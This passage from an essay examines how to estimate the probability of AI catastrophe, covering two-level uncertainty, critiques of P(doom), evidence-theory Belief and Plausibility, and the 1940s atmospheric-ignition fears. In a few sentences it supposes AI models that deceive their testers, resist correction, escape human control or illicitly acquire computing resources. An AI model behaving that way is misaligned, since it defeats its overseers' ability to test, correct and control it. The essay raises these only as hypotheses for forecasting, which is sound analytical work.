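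The main objection to separating the two levels is that how an uncertainty is labelled depends partly on what the modeller plans to do. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, point out that modellers call uncertainty epistemic when they see a way to reduce it and aleatory when they don't. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, adapt the argument to a chatbot that is unsure what a user wants. Its uncertainty is reducible while it can still ask a follow-up question but becomes irreducible when it has to answer, though nothing about the user has changed.

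In the 1990s a committee of experts recommended that every study of earthquake hazard separate the two kinds of uncertainty and display them in full. A National Academies panel objected in *Treatment of Uncertainty* that the result depends on an almost arbitrary choice of model. Suppose one team assumes that earthquakes strike at random across a region, which gives a certain site a 1% chance of a damaging one within fifty years. Another team thinks that only a hidden fault could cause one there. It has a credence of 10% that the fault exists, and puts the chance of a damaging earthquake at 10% if it does and at zero if it doesn't. Both teams have an overall credence of 1% in a damaging earthquake, but the first reports a median chance of 1% and a 95th percentile of 1%, while the second reports a median of zero and a 95th percentile of 10%.

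Harriet's figures have the same weakness. Before she divided the cautious model, the median chance of doom across her models was 1%. Dividing it lowered the median to 0.8% before she had received any news.

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty contradict each other. Their example amounts to a coin with the same face on both sides, where a learner knows that the chance of heads is either 0 or 1 but can't tell which. On one definition, epistemic uncertainty is how much the remaining models disagree, so here it is as high as possible. On another, it depends on how many models remain possible, so here it is close to zero because only two are left. But this dispute is about how to measure ignorance with a single number, and a two-level estimate avoids it by listing both possibilities with their credences.

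They also describe tests of twelve machine-learning methods that produce separate scores for aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. For every method, the two scores ranked cases in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they were probably measuring much the same thing. This is a good reason to distrust automatic scores meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It is a weaker objection to Harriet's table, because she chose her models herself and anyone can see what they are.

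*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to researchers using two terms, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for too many different quantities. Researchers want to know how uncertain a prediction is, how that uncertainty would change with more data, how accurate the predictions are and how widely the data vary, and two terms can't cover all four.

### Naming the model and the purpose

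Defenders of two-level estimates can accept most of this. They need only report that the chance is 1% under a particular model, that their credence in the model is 70%, and what decision the estimate is for. They can do this without claiming that some uncertainty is irreducible in itself. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think the labels are useful within a model because they show which uncertainties more work could reduce. They also warn that ignorance can make random events depend on each other, as with machine B and its backup, and that analysts may miss this dependence if they treat everything as chance. Kirchhof and colleagues would also keep both words, provided that people who use them explain exactly what they mean and what task the estimate is for.

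How finely to divide a model depends on its purpose. An insurer with no influence over laboratories could leave the cautious model whole and use the 1%. A government deciding which laboratories to inspect would need the version with weak, moderate and strong safeguards, and probably a much finer one. An analyst can also check whether the labels matter by relabelling an uncertainty and seeing whether the advice changes. Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, set out to do this with a model of nuclear safety. The advice does sometimes change. Hickey found in *Alternative metrics for design decisions* that treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately can lead engineers to a different design.

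The earthquake panel took a position between stating one credence and stating two levels. Drawing on a study by the engineer Daniele Veneziano, it concluded that decision-makers need only the mean hazard if nobody expects that mean to change during the life of a project. If it may change, they should also consider what it might become. Suppose a plant's owner can build to a tougher standard now for an extra $20 million, or wait and pay $100 million to strengthen the plant if the estimated hazard later exceeds a legal limit. If the estimate can't change, waiting costs nothing. If there is a 30% probability that new research will push it over the limit, waiting has an expected cost of $30 million, so the owner should build to the tougher standard, even though today's mean can be the same in both cases.

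For most users, the panel preferred to show each expert's mean estimate side by side, which is simpler than showing full curves. Means don't depend on where an expert draws the line between chance and ignorance, and the spread between experts gives a rough idea of where the consensus might move. The panel admitted that this works properly only if later evidence proves one of the present experts right.

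Percentiles, by contrast, mean little unless the reader knows which models produced them. *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that, even then, separating the two kinds of uncertainty can lead people to misread the confidence bounds on a probability. In the reactor example, a reader could mistake the 95th percentile for a 95% probability that no accident will happen.

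Naming the models doesn't make it easier to assign credences to them. The reactor engineers could use 1,000 reactor-years of experience to correct their 4% credence in the most dangerous frequency. Harriet has no comparable record for correcting her 5% credence in the doom model, and nearly all of her 5.7% depends on that credence.

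## The view that AI risk should not be given as one probability

Some critics would rather Harriet did not publish her 5.7%, and their objections also apply to her table of three models. Some of them think the evidence is too thin to justify a number to the public. Others think that no evidence short of a catastrophe could settle the number, or that probability is the wrong tool for describing ignorance.

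### What a government would have to justify

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare P(doom) to a forecast that aliens have an 80% chance of landing on Earth within ten years. Readers would want to see the evidence for the alien forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should expect the same for P(doom). They don't mind researchers or companies using such forecasts, but they think governments should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. On their view, a government that stopped companies from releasing AI models openly would owe those companies an explanation of the risk, and an expert's unexplained estimate of 10% would not be enough.

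They know of only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. A forecaster can count similar past cases, deduce the figure from a trusted model, or point to a good forecasting record.

In one story, Sherlock Holmes deduces that the probability of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining deduction with counting. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, while physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will handle AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI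 will need about as many computations as the brain performs, but that assumption is much weaker than any in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

### The reference class problem

Counting past cases requires a reference class, the set of similar cases from which someone takes a frequency. Suppose that 5% of drivers in a city have an accident each year, as do 5.5% of those in their thirties and 4.6% of those with a certain model of car. A 35-year-old who drives that car belongs to all three classes, so it is unclear which figure applies. The insurer could look only at drivers in their thirties with that car, but there may be just forty of them, and adding enough further details would leave a class with one member. An insurer can tolerate this ambiguity because the three figures differ by at most about 20%.

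The answers differ far more for AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Calling the number a credence does not avoid the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every leading interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, although philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists. A subjective Bayesian who asks only for consistency does not need a reference class, but also has no grounds for preferring 1% to 60%. One who wants credences to follow the evidence must decide which past frequencies are relevant, which amounts to choosing a reference class. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities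 in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise locates the difficulty in deciding which objective facts should constrain a credence.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when someone makes many predictions at once, statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem efficiently, though they cannot solve it for any individual case. An insurer can be right about drivers as a group while being wrong about many of them, but a government deciding about AI catastrophe has only one case to predict.

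Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs from other subjects only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. Their argument therefore depends on how widely the estimates vary. They cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which the 75th percentile estimate of extinction risk among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters.

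### Why a good track record doesn't settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's success on other questions does not make their estimate of AI risk trustworthy. Their example is that someone who is excellent at predicting elections would not persuade anybody that aliens were about to land. They also show that the usual measures of forecasting accuracy barely change when a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events.

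Two hypothetical forecasters know the true chance of every event they forecast, and those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true chance. The other does too, except that events with a chance below 1% get 1%, even if their true chance is one in a million. The first forecaster is plainly better, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make something like 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of having the better logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. On the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would need about a trillion.

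Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one set may be easier. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough on either score, still far more than a person could answer. The number falls quickly as the exaggeration grows, and for a forecaster who never goes below 10%, about 1,000 shared questions would be enough. A track record could therefore be used to detect a habit of giving 10% to things that almost never happen, but not to tell whether the same habit affected the forecaster's view of AI.

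Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer the top of their range. They add in a footnote that the scores reward reporting the mean of that range, when the median may be closer to what people intuitively call a true belief. This gap between mean and median is a weak reason to suspect inflation, because the mean is the forecaster's overall credence. In the reactor example, the mean was more than six times the median even though nobody had exaggerated.

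### Whether anything could correct a P(doom)

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) argues that a probability is useful only if evidence could show it to be wrong, and that P(doom) fails this test. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the same records would have shown his mistake. But a P(doom) of 30% is consistent with AI going well and with AI going badly, so neither outcome would show it to be wrong.

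No single outcome can prove a forecast between 0 and 100% wrong, and that includes a 17% forecast of a ceasefire. The essay responds that the ceasefire forecaster also gives 17% to hundreds of other events, and about 17% of them happen. The objection to P(doom) is therefore that there are no comparable forecasts to check it against, which is also Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records. Extreme estimates are easier to correct. If no catastrophe has happened by 2031, someone who was 99% sure of one by 2030 has seen an outcome they gave a 1% chance.

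The essay's better point is that AI researchers can measure how often current alignment methods fail, but have no tested model that turns such measurements into a probability of extinction. Epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, put hospitalisation rates into models that predicted deaths, and could then check the predictions against actual deaths. A forecaster of AI risk can move a P(doom) from 5% to 7.5% by replacing one story about how AI causes disaster with another, and no evidence would contradict the change.

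This criticism is fair when a forecast gives only a bare number, but less fair when it also shows the parts behind the number, because evidence can correct some of those parts before any catastrophe. Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build certain AI systems at an affordable cost by 2070, can be checked against ordinary evidence. Robins changed a credence about alignment after reading one paper. The later premises are harder to check, especially the step from large-scale damage to permanent disempowerment, and an error there could go unnoticed.

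Cosmos Institute wants researchers to replace the single probability with falsifiable claims, for instance that a certain kind of training produces deceptive behaviour or that models above some level of ability resist correction. Forecasters also need such claims to improve the parts of an estimate. Cosmos Institute admits that these claims alone do not settle how to divide money between AI safety and pandemic preparedness, but points out that governments already pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability of the next pandemic. Governments can fund several approaches at once, start with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, and require observable milestones before spending more.

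### When rival theories fit the same evidence

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that new evidence will not bring people with different credences about AI risk into agreement, as a Bayesian might hope it would. In the post's terms, a probability is canonical if it stays stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The risk of a large asteroid impact is canonical even though nobody has witnessed one, because each new observation of an orbit narrows the possibilities in the same way for everyone.

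The argument uses Bayes' theorem in the form

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is on one theory divided by how probable it is on the other. Suppose that on a dangerous theory of AI the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and on a safe theory it is 1%. One person has a credence of 80% in the dangerous theory and another has 5%, so their overall credences in catastrophe are 40.2% and 3.5%. Another year passes without a catastrophe. If both theories predicted a quiet year, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither person should move. A thousand quiet years would leave them just as far apart if both theories had predicted those too.

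| Evidence favouring the dangerous theory | First person's overall credence | Second person's overall credence |
|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood ratio of 1) | 40.2% | 3.5% |
| Ten separate findings, each with a ratio of 2 | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| Sixty monthly findings, each with a ratio of 1.1 | 50.0% | 47.1% |

The table's last row is a problem for the argument. A single finding with a ratio of 1.1 is weak evidence, but sixty independent ones that point the same way have a combined ratio of about 300. The argument therefore holds only if the combined ratio stays near 1 however much people learn, and this doesn't follow from each piece of evidence barely discriminating between the theories.

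That is plausible for quiet years, at least if the dangerous theory predicts no danger until AI becomes much more capable. It is much less plausible for everything else people observe, because theories of AI catastrophe also have implications for whether training gives models hidden goals, whether models resist correction, how quickly AI can improve itself and how governments respond to accidents. In titotal's example, a single result about self-improvement tripled Harriet's overall credence in doom.

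Evidence can still favour one theory over the other, even if a defender of the argument replies that people can adjust either theory to fit whatever has happened so far. Suppose the safe theory came in four equally credible versions, each predicting a different rate at which models deceive their testers, and researchers find the rate that only one version predicted. If the dangerous theory had predicted that rate all along, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in its favour. Someone who now keeps only the successful version of the safe theory must also accept that that version started with a quarter of the theory's credence.

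The post also argues that the same evidence can push people's estimates further apart. Suppose a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software. Someone who worries mainly about control may think that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to restrain it, and raise their estimate. Someone who expects society to adapt may think the discovery will act as a warning and lead to better regulation, and lower theirs. Both responses can be reasonable. But the second person has predicted better regulation, so if none follows, they have reason to doubt their theory.

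The post's main illustration is a dispute between Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom compares building advanced AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without AI. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. A footnote acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't defend any particular P(doom) and works through values from 1% to 99%. The dispute is mostly about how to decide, so it is poor support for a claim about evidence.

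Even ideal reasoners can begin with different credences. The post assumes that they give more credence to theories with shorter descriptions, halving it for each extra bit of computer code, but a theory may be short in one programming language and long in another. A theorem limits this difference to the length of the programs that translate between the languages. If those programs total ten bits, the reasoners' odds can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The post presents this limit as proof that P(doom) cannot take just any value. Yet it also describes the length of the translation between real worldviews as "massive", and a limit of hundreds of bits would rule out almost no values.

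Definitions of doom that refer to the whole of the future cause another difficulty. If doom means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can confirm it, because humanity might recover later. Any test that a forecaster applies to a simulated future must stop at some point, and will sometimes give the wrong answer. Definitions with a deadline avoid this problem. For example, anyone alive in 2051 could check whether AI had killed a tenth of humanity by 2050.

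The post's remedy is sensible even for someone who rejects its premise. People with opposing theories should agree in advance on an observable event that must come before catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of computing resources illicitly and on its own. They should also agree on which way each result would move their estimates. Later observations would distinguish between the theories and bring the estimates together.

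### Belief and Plausibility

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) takes a similar view of epistemic uncertainty about AI. He proposes describing it with two numbers from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

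Suppose someone is about to roll a six-sided die but has seen only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank.

| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? (Belief) | One side certainly has a star | 1/6 |
| How far could a star still be likely? (Plausibility) | Four sides have a star or might have one | 4/6 |
| How probable is a star? | One of the three visible sides has a star | 1/3 |

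The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden sides. Lohn records the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the outcome will occur, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

A two-level estimate for the same die would list the possible numbers of stars, from one to four, and give each number a credence and the chance of rolling a star, which ranges from 1/6 to 4/6. Belief and Plausibility here are the lowest and highest of those chances, so someone can use them to describe the die without inventing credences about sides that nobody has seen.

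Lohn illustrates the appeal of this view with a courtroom example in which a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has 80% Belief in his guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man. The triplet is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2]. When an expert says "20% risk of catastrophe", the remaining 80% could likewise be confidence that AI will be safe or mostly ignorance, and Lohn would ask the expert which.

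### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and that neither admits any ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. If their evidence is independent, the method multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

Both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

Both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

In conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

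Dempster's rule discards the conflict of 0.29 and rescales the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / (1 − 0.29) = 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042, because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

Lohn also works out what happens if the experts are ignorant about everything beyond their 15% and 20%, and what happens if an analyst treats both as only 30% reliable.

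| How the analyst reads the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| No ignorance | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| All the rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

It may seem strange that Dempster's rule can turn 15% and 20% into 4.2%. With no ignorance, it gives the same result as Bayes' theorem for two people who started from 50% and then saw separate evidence. Each has moved down from 50%, so their combined evidence moves the estimate further down. The starting point matters enormously. If both experts had started from 1%, their evidence would have pushed them up, and the combined odds would be

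(15/85) × (20/80) × 99 = 4.4

or a credence of about 81%. Dempster's rule has no place for that information.

It is also doubtful that AI experts' evidence is independent, since they mostly read the same research. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric average of their triplets and rescales the result. For the two experts whose triplets include no ignorance, this gives about 17%.

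Lohn acknowledges that no rule suits every case and that some produce paradoxes. In a well-known example, one doctor gives 99% to meningitis and 1% to a tumour, while another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives 100% to a tumour, because it is the only diagnosis that both consider possible.

### From a triplet back to a probability

Lohn converts triplets into probabilities with the formula

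p = C / (C + N)

For the die this gives (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3, as before. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] describes someone who knows almost nothing, and the formula gives 0.001 / 0.004 = 25%. According to a footnote, ignorance here acts like a uniform prior of 0.5. But splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety gives 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, or about 50%. The formula instead divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence, so that a sliver of evidence amounting to 0.4% of the total fixes the whole probability. (The footnote can be defended if the ratio of C to N is a likelihood ratio, because even odds multiplied by 1/3 give 25%. In that case, though, the amount of ignorance makes no difference at all.)

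The formula does worse when there is no evidence against a claim. It turns the jury's [0.8, 0, 0.2] into a 100% probability of guilt, although Lohn says nobody has a basis for judging how far above 80% the probability is. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it divides zero by zero. Lohn's suggestion that sceptical and concerned forecasters could share the same Belief while their probabilities differ 250-fold also depends on this conversion.

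No formula can do this without an assumption about what is unknown. If each hidden side of the die has a 50% chance of having a star, the probability of rolling a star is 5/12, not 1/3. So analysts who want triplets should ask experts for them directly rather than try to recover them from published probabilities.

Lohn grants that Belief and Plausibility are as much an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" as probability is, and that they could be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He thinks they could also be more accurate if judging an expert's reliability is easier than judging the expert's claim. He mainly wants clearer communication. He recommends still asking for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Policymakers could do that without adopting any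 of his rules for combining the answers.

### Deciding without a probability

The operator's $30 million safeguard was worth buying at any credence in failure above 6%. An operator who declines to give a probability must still decide whether to buy it. If Belief in failure is 3% and Plausibility is 32%, the threshold lies between them, so the two numbers do not determine the choice. An operator who acted on Plausibility alone would buy protection against almost anything poorly understood, while one who acted on Belief alone would ignore nearly every new danger. For example, the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has a Plausibility of 99.7% and a Belief of 0.1%.

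Someone whose probability is a range, say 3% to 32%, can avoid de Finetti's Dutch book. They could pay at most $3 for a ticket worth $100 if the machine fails, sell one for no less than $32, and decline every offer in between. Governments cannot decline to choose on AI because, as Price (2023) points out in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, doing nothing is itself one of the options. Price adds that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement.

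Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but they had no large trials to rely on. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100. These estimates were rough and differed a thousandfold, but they mattered to the decision to launch.

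Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The $30 million safeguard fails this test, because its price is wasted if the machine cannot fail. But at a 10% risk, it saves $20 million on average. An operator who rejects it for failing the test is acting as if the risk were below 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities.

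This reply to the critics is limited because buying the safeguard shows only that the operator treats the risk as above 6%. An operator who dislikes unknown odds might buy it even if they estimate the risk at 4%. A government may also need to know only whether a risk is above or below some threshold, and that claim is easier to defend in public than a precise figure.

Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor most about who has to prove their case. Price holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so the burden falls on those who dismiss the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict people's freedom, so they discuss only the biases that raise estimates of AI risk, not those that lower them. They also fear that multiplying a small probability by the value of humanity's whole future could justify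 almost any policy. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer will persuade only people who already give those probabilities some weight, and Narayanan and Kapoor think experts speculating about extinction know no more than anyone else.

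## Does an AI catastrophe have an objective chance?

Forecasters who give a P(doom) may be trying to estimate a chance that exists whether or not anyone can work it out. But the only such chances may be 0 and 1. Physicists faced the same question in the 1940s, when some of them feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2002) thinks this was the first time scientists seriously considered whether an experiment could end life on Earth.

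### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set off fusion in the atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb made the air around it hot enough for fusion, the energy released might heat the next layer of air, and the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's work in Chicago. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did a calculation, and in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

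The best-known calculation is in a report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote at Los Alamos in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy, mostly as X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where they were unsure, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, for example that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough.

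Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* (2026), a post that works through the report, puts the losses at 1.6 times the gains in the worst case. That case would require billions of degrees throughout a ball of air 57 metres in radius, while a bomb produces only millions of degrees at its centre. The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, measurements by physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had estimated.

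### The figure of three in a million

Few people outside the project knew about any of this until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation had put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

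Compton's figure, unlike the 1946 report and Bethe's reply, is hearsay. It comes from Buck's paraphrase, fourteen years after the test, and the 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe or anything from which to derive one. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the figure, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

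In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his MIT students revived the comparison by proposing a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had found a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The Guardian and Horgan both give Compton's odds as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck reported.

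### How the chance could be zero and the credence higher

Bethe's reply to Dudley was about chance. Whether a bomb can ignite the air depends on the laws of physics, the composition of the air and the design of the bomb, so a million bombs like the first one would all have left the atmosphere intact, and the chance of ignition was already zero when Teller raised the question.

A physicist in Berkeley who had heard Teller's question but had not yet done the calculation could not have known that. A credence of 1% in ignition might have been reasonable, and the calculation would then have lowered it to nearly zero without changing anything about the air. Some doubt could have remained, since calculations can contain mistakes. Wiescher and Langanke point out that in 1945 nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so physicists could not yet rule ignition out.

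If Compton did give the figure of three in a million, it makes sense only as a credence. To defend that credence, he would have needed some reason to think that the physics had about that probability of being wrong, and there is no sign that he had one.

Bethe's statements before 1975 left room for doubt. Time reported that he told a Senate committee it "seems extremely unlikely that there will be any possibility" of igniting the air or sea. "Possibility" refers to what the bombs could do, and "extremely unlikely" to how sure Bethe was about it. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called the bombs safe "by enormous margins", but allowed that some scientists might see a remote chance that the underlying theory was false. By 1991 he remembered being completely certain. In a comment included in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian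 Alex Wellerstein says he suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down the concerns of 1945.

Physicists can also put an upper limit on a chance without estimating it. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists reasoned that the same kind of matter would destroy stars, and used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over ten years. Kent stresses that the chance may well be lower than this limit, and it is exactly zero if current theory is right.

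Whether the chance of catastrophe is zero or just small affects what a successful test can show. A process with a real chance of three in a million would almost certainly pass its first test, and would be just as dangerous on the second. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* assumes, for the sake of argument, that one explosion settles whether any later bomb could ignite the atmosphere. That would hold for bombs of the same design in the same surroundings, but larger bombs had a smaller safety margin. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked another group of physicists to redo the calculation.

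In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to build AI with the decision to test a bomb that scientists thought might ignite the atmosphere. The post on the 1946 report replies that physicists had found the probability to be "zero with reasonable certainty", a phrase that combines a chance of zero with high credence in that chance. The post is right about the chance, but Zhao's comparison is about people who go ahead while they are still unsure, and Wiescher and Langanke's account suggests that some room for doubt remained in July 1945.

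### Theories of chance and an event that happens once

Whether an AI catastrophe has an objective chance depends partly on what a chance is. On the frequency theory, an event's chance is the share of cases in which it would happen if the set-up were repeated endlessly. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* distinguishes the probability that any roll of two fair dice gives a double six, which belongs to the whole class of rolls and never changes, from the probability that one particular roll does, which can change over time.

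The frequency theory suits questions about a whole class of events. For an existential catastrophe, a frequentist has to imagine history running many times, as Kaplan and Garrick did with reactors, and then decide what differs between the runs. If nothing differs and the laws of nature are deterministic, every run ends the same way. If the skill of AI researchers or the caution of governments differs, the frequency depends on how widely they vary, and no fact about the world seems to determine that.

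On the propensity theory, a chance is a tendency of the set-up, so a single event, such as the decay of one radium atom, can have a chance. But people usually learn how strong a tendency is by observing many similar cases, and there are none for AI catastrophe. Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, argues that chance can't be reduced to either propensity or frequency.

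David Lewis later developed a third theory. Schwarz (2014), in *Best System Approaches to Chance*, describes chance on this view as a kind of statistical summary of what actually happens. Many theories could summarise the world's complete history, past and future. The best one strikes the best balance between simplicity, informativeness and fit with that history, and the chances are the probabilities it contains. It might include the decay rate of radium, because one number sums up a vast number of decays. It would be unlikely to include a special law for AI catastrophes, since it would be simpler to record whether one happened.

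The catastrophe could still have an objective chance under more general laws. If quantum mechanics is correct and truly random, the present state of the world may fix some chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. That chance would shift from day to day, like the chance that Lewis's walker reaches the centre of the labyrinth. It might be 2% today, or 90%, but nobody could calculate it, because that would require simulating every brain and computer on Earth. A forecaster's credence could be an average over the possible values of this chance, but knowing that the chance exists doesn't help the forecaster choose a number.

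### How a roulette wheel can have a chance

Lewis thought that if the laws of nature are deterministic, every chance is 0 or 1. Handfield and Wilson, in *Chance and Context*, object that this doesn't fit the way people ordinarily talk about chance. Most people would say that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads whatever physicists discover about determinism. Handfield and Wilson make chance relative to a body of evidence. The chance of heads would be 50% given only that the coin is fair, but 0 or 1 given its exact speed and spin, and the more detailed evidence takes priority.

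Evidence alone doesn't explain why the figure is 50% rather than, say, 70%. To explain that, philosophers turn to the method of arbitrary functions, which Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré developed in the late nineteenth century.

A simplified roulette wheel has 36 equal pockets, alternately red and black. The croupier's push turns the wheel between ten and twenty times, and the strength of the push determines where it stops. As the push increases from weakest to strongest, the stopping point moves through 360 pockets. The possible pushes therefore fall into 360 narrow bands that lead alternately to red and black, starting with red and ending with black.

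If every stopping point in that range is equally likely, red and black each have a probability of 50%. Now suppose the croupier prefers hard pushes, so that the likelihood climbs steadily from zero at ten turns to its highest value at twenty. Each black band is then slightly more likely than the red band before it, but only slightly, because the two are so close together. With n bands, the probability of black is

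1/2 + 1/(2n)

or 50.14% for 360 bands. The croupier's habits would matter much more if the wheel barely moved.

| Number of bands | Black, if all stopping points are equally likely | Black, if the croupier prefers hard pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 360 | 50% | 50.14% |

Within any small range of pushes, the same proportion leads to black, a property the philosopher Michael Strevens calls microconstancy. Almost any smooth spread of pushes therefore gives nearly the same probability of black. But a croupier who could control the push precisely enough could make the wheel stop on black every time.

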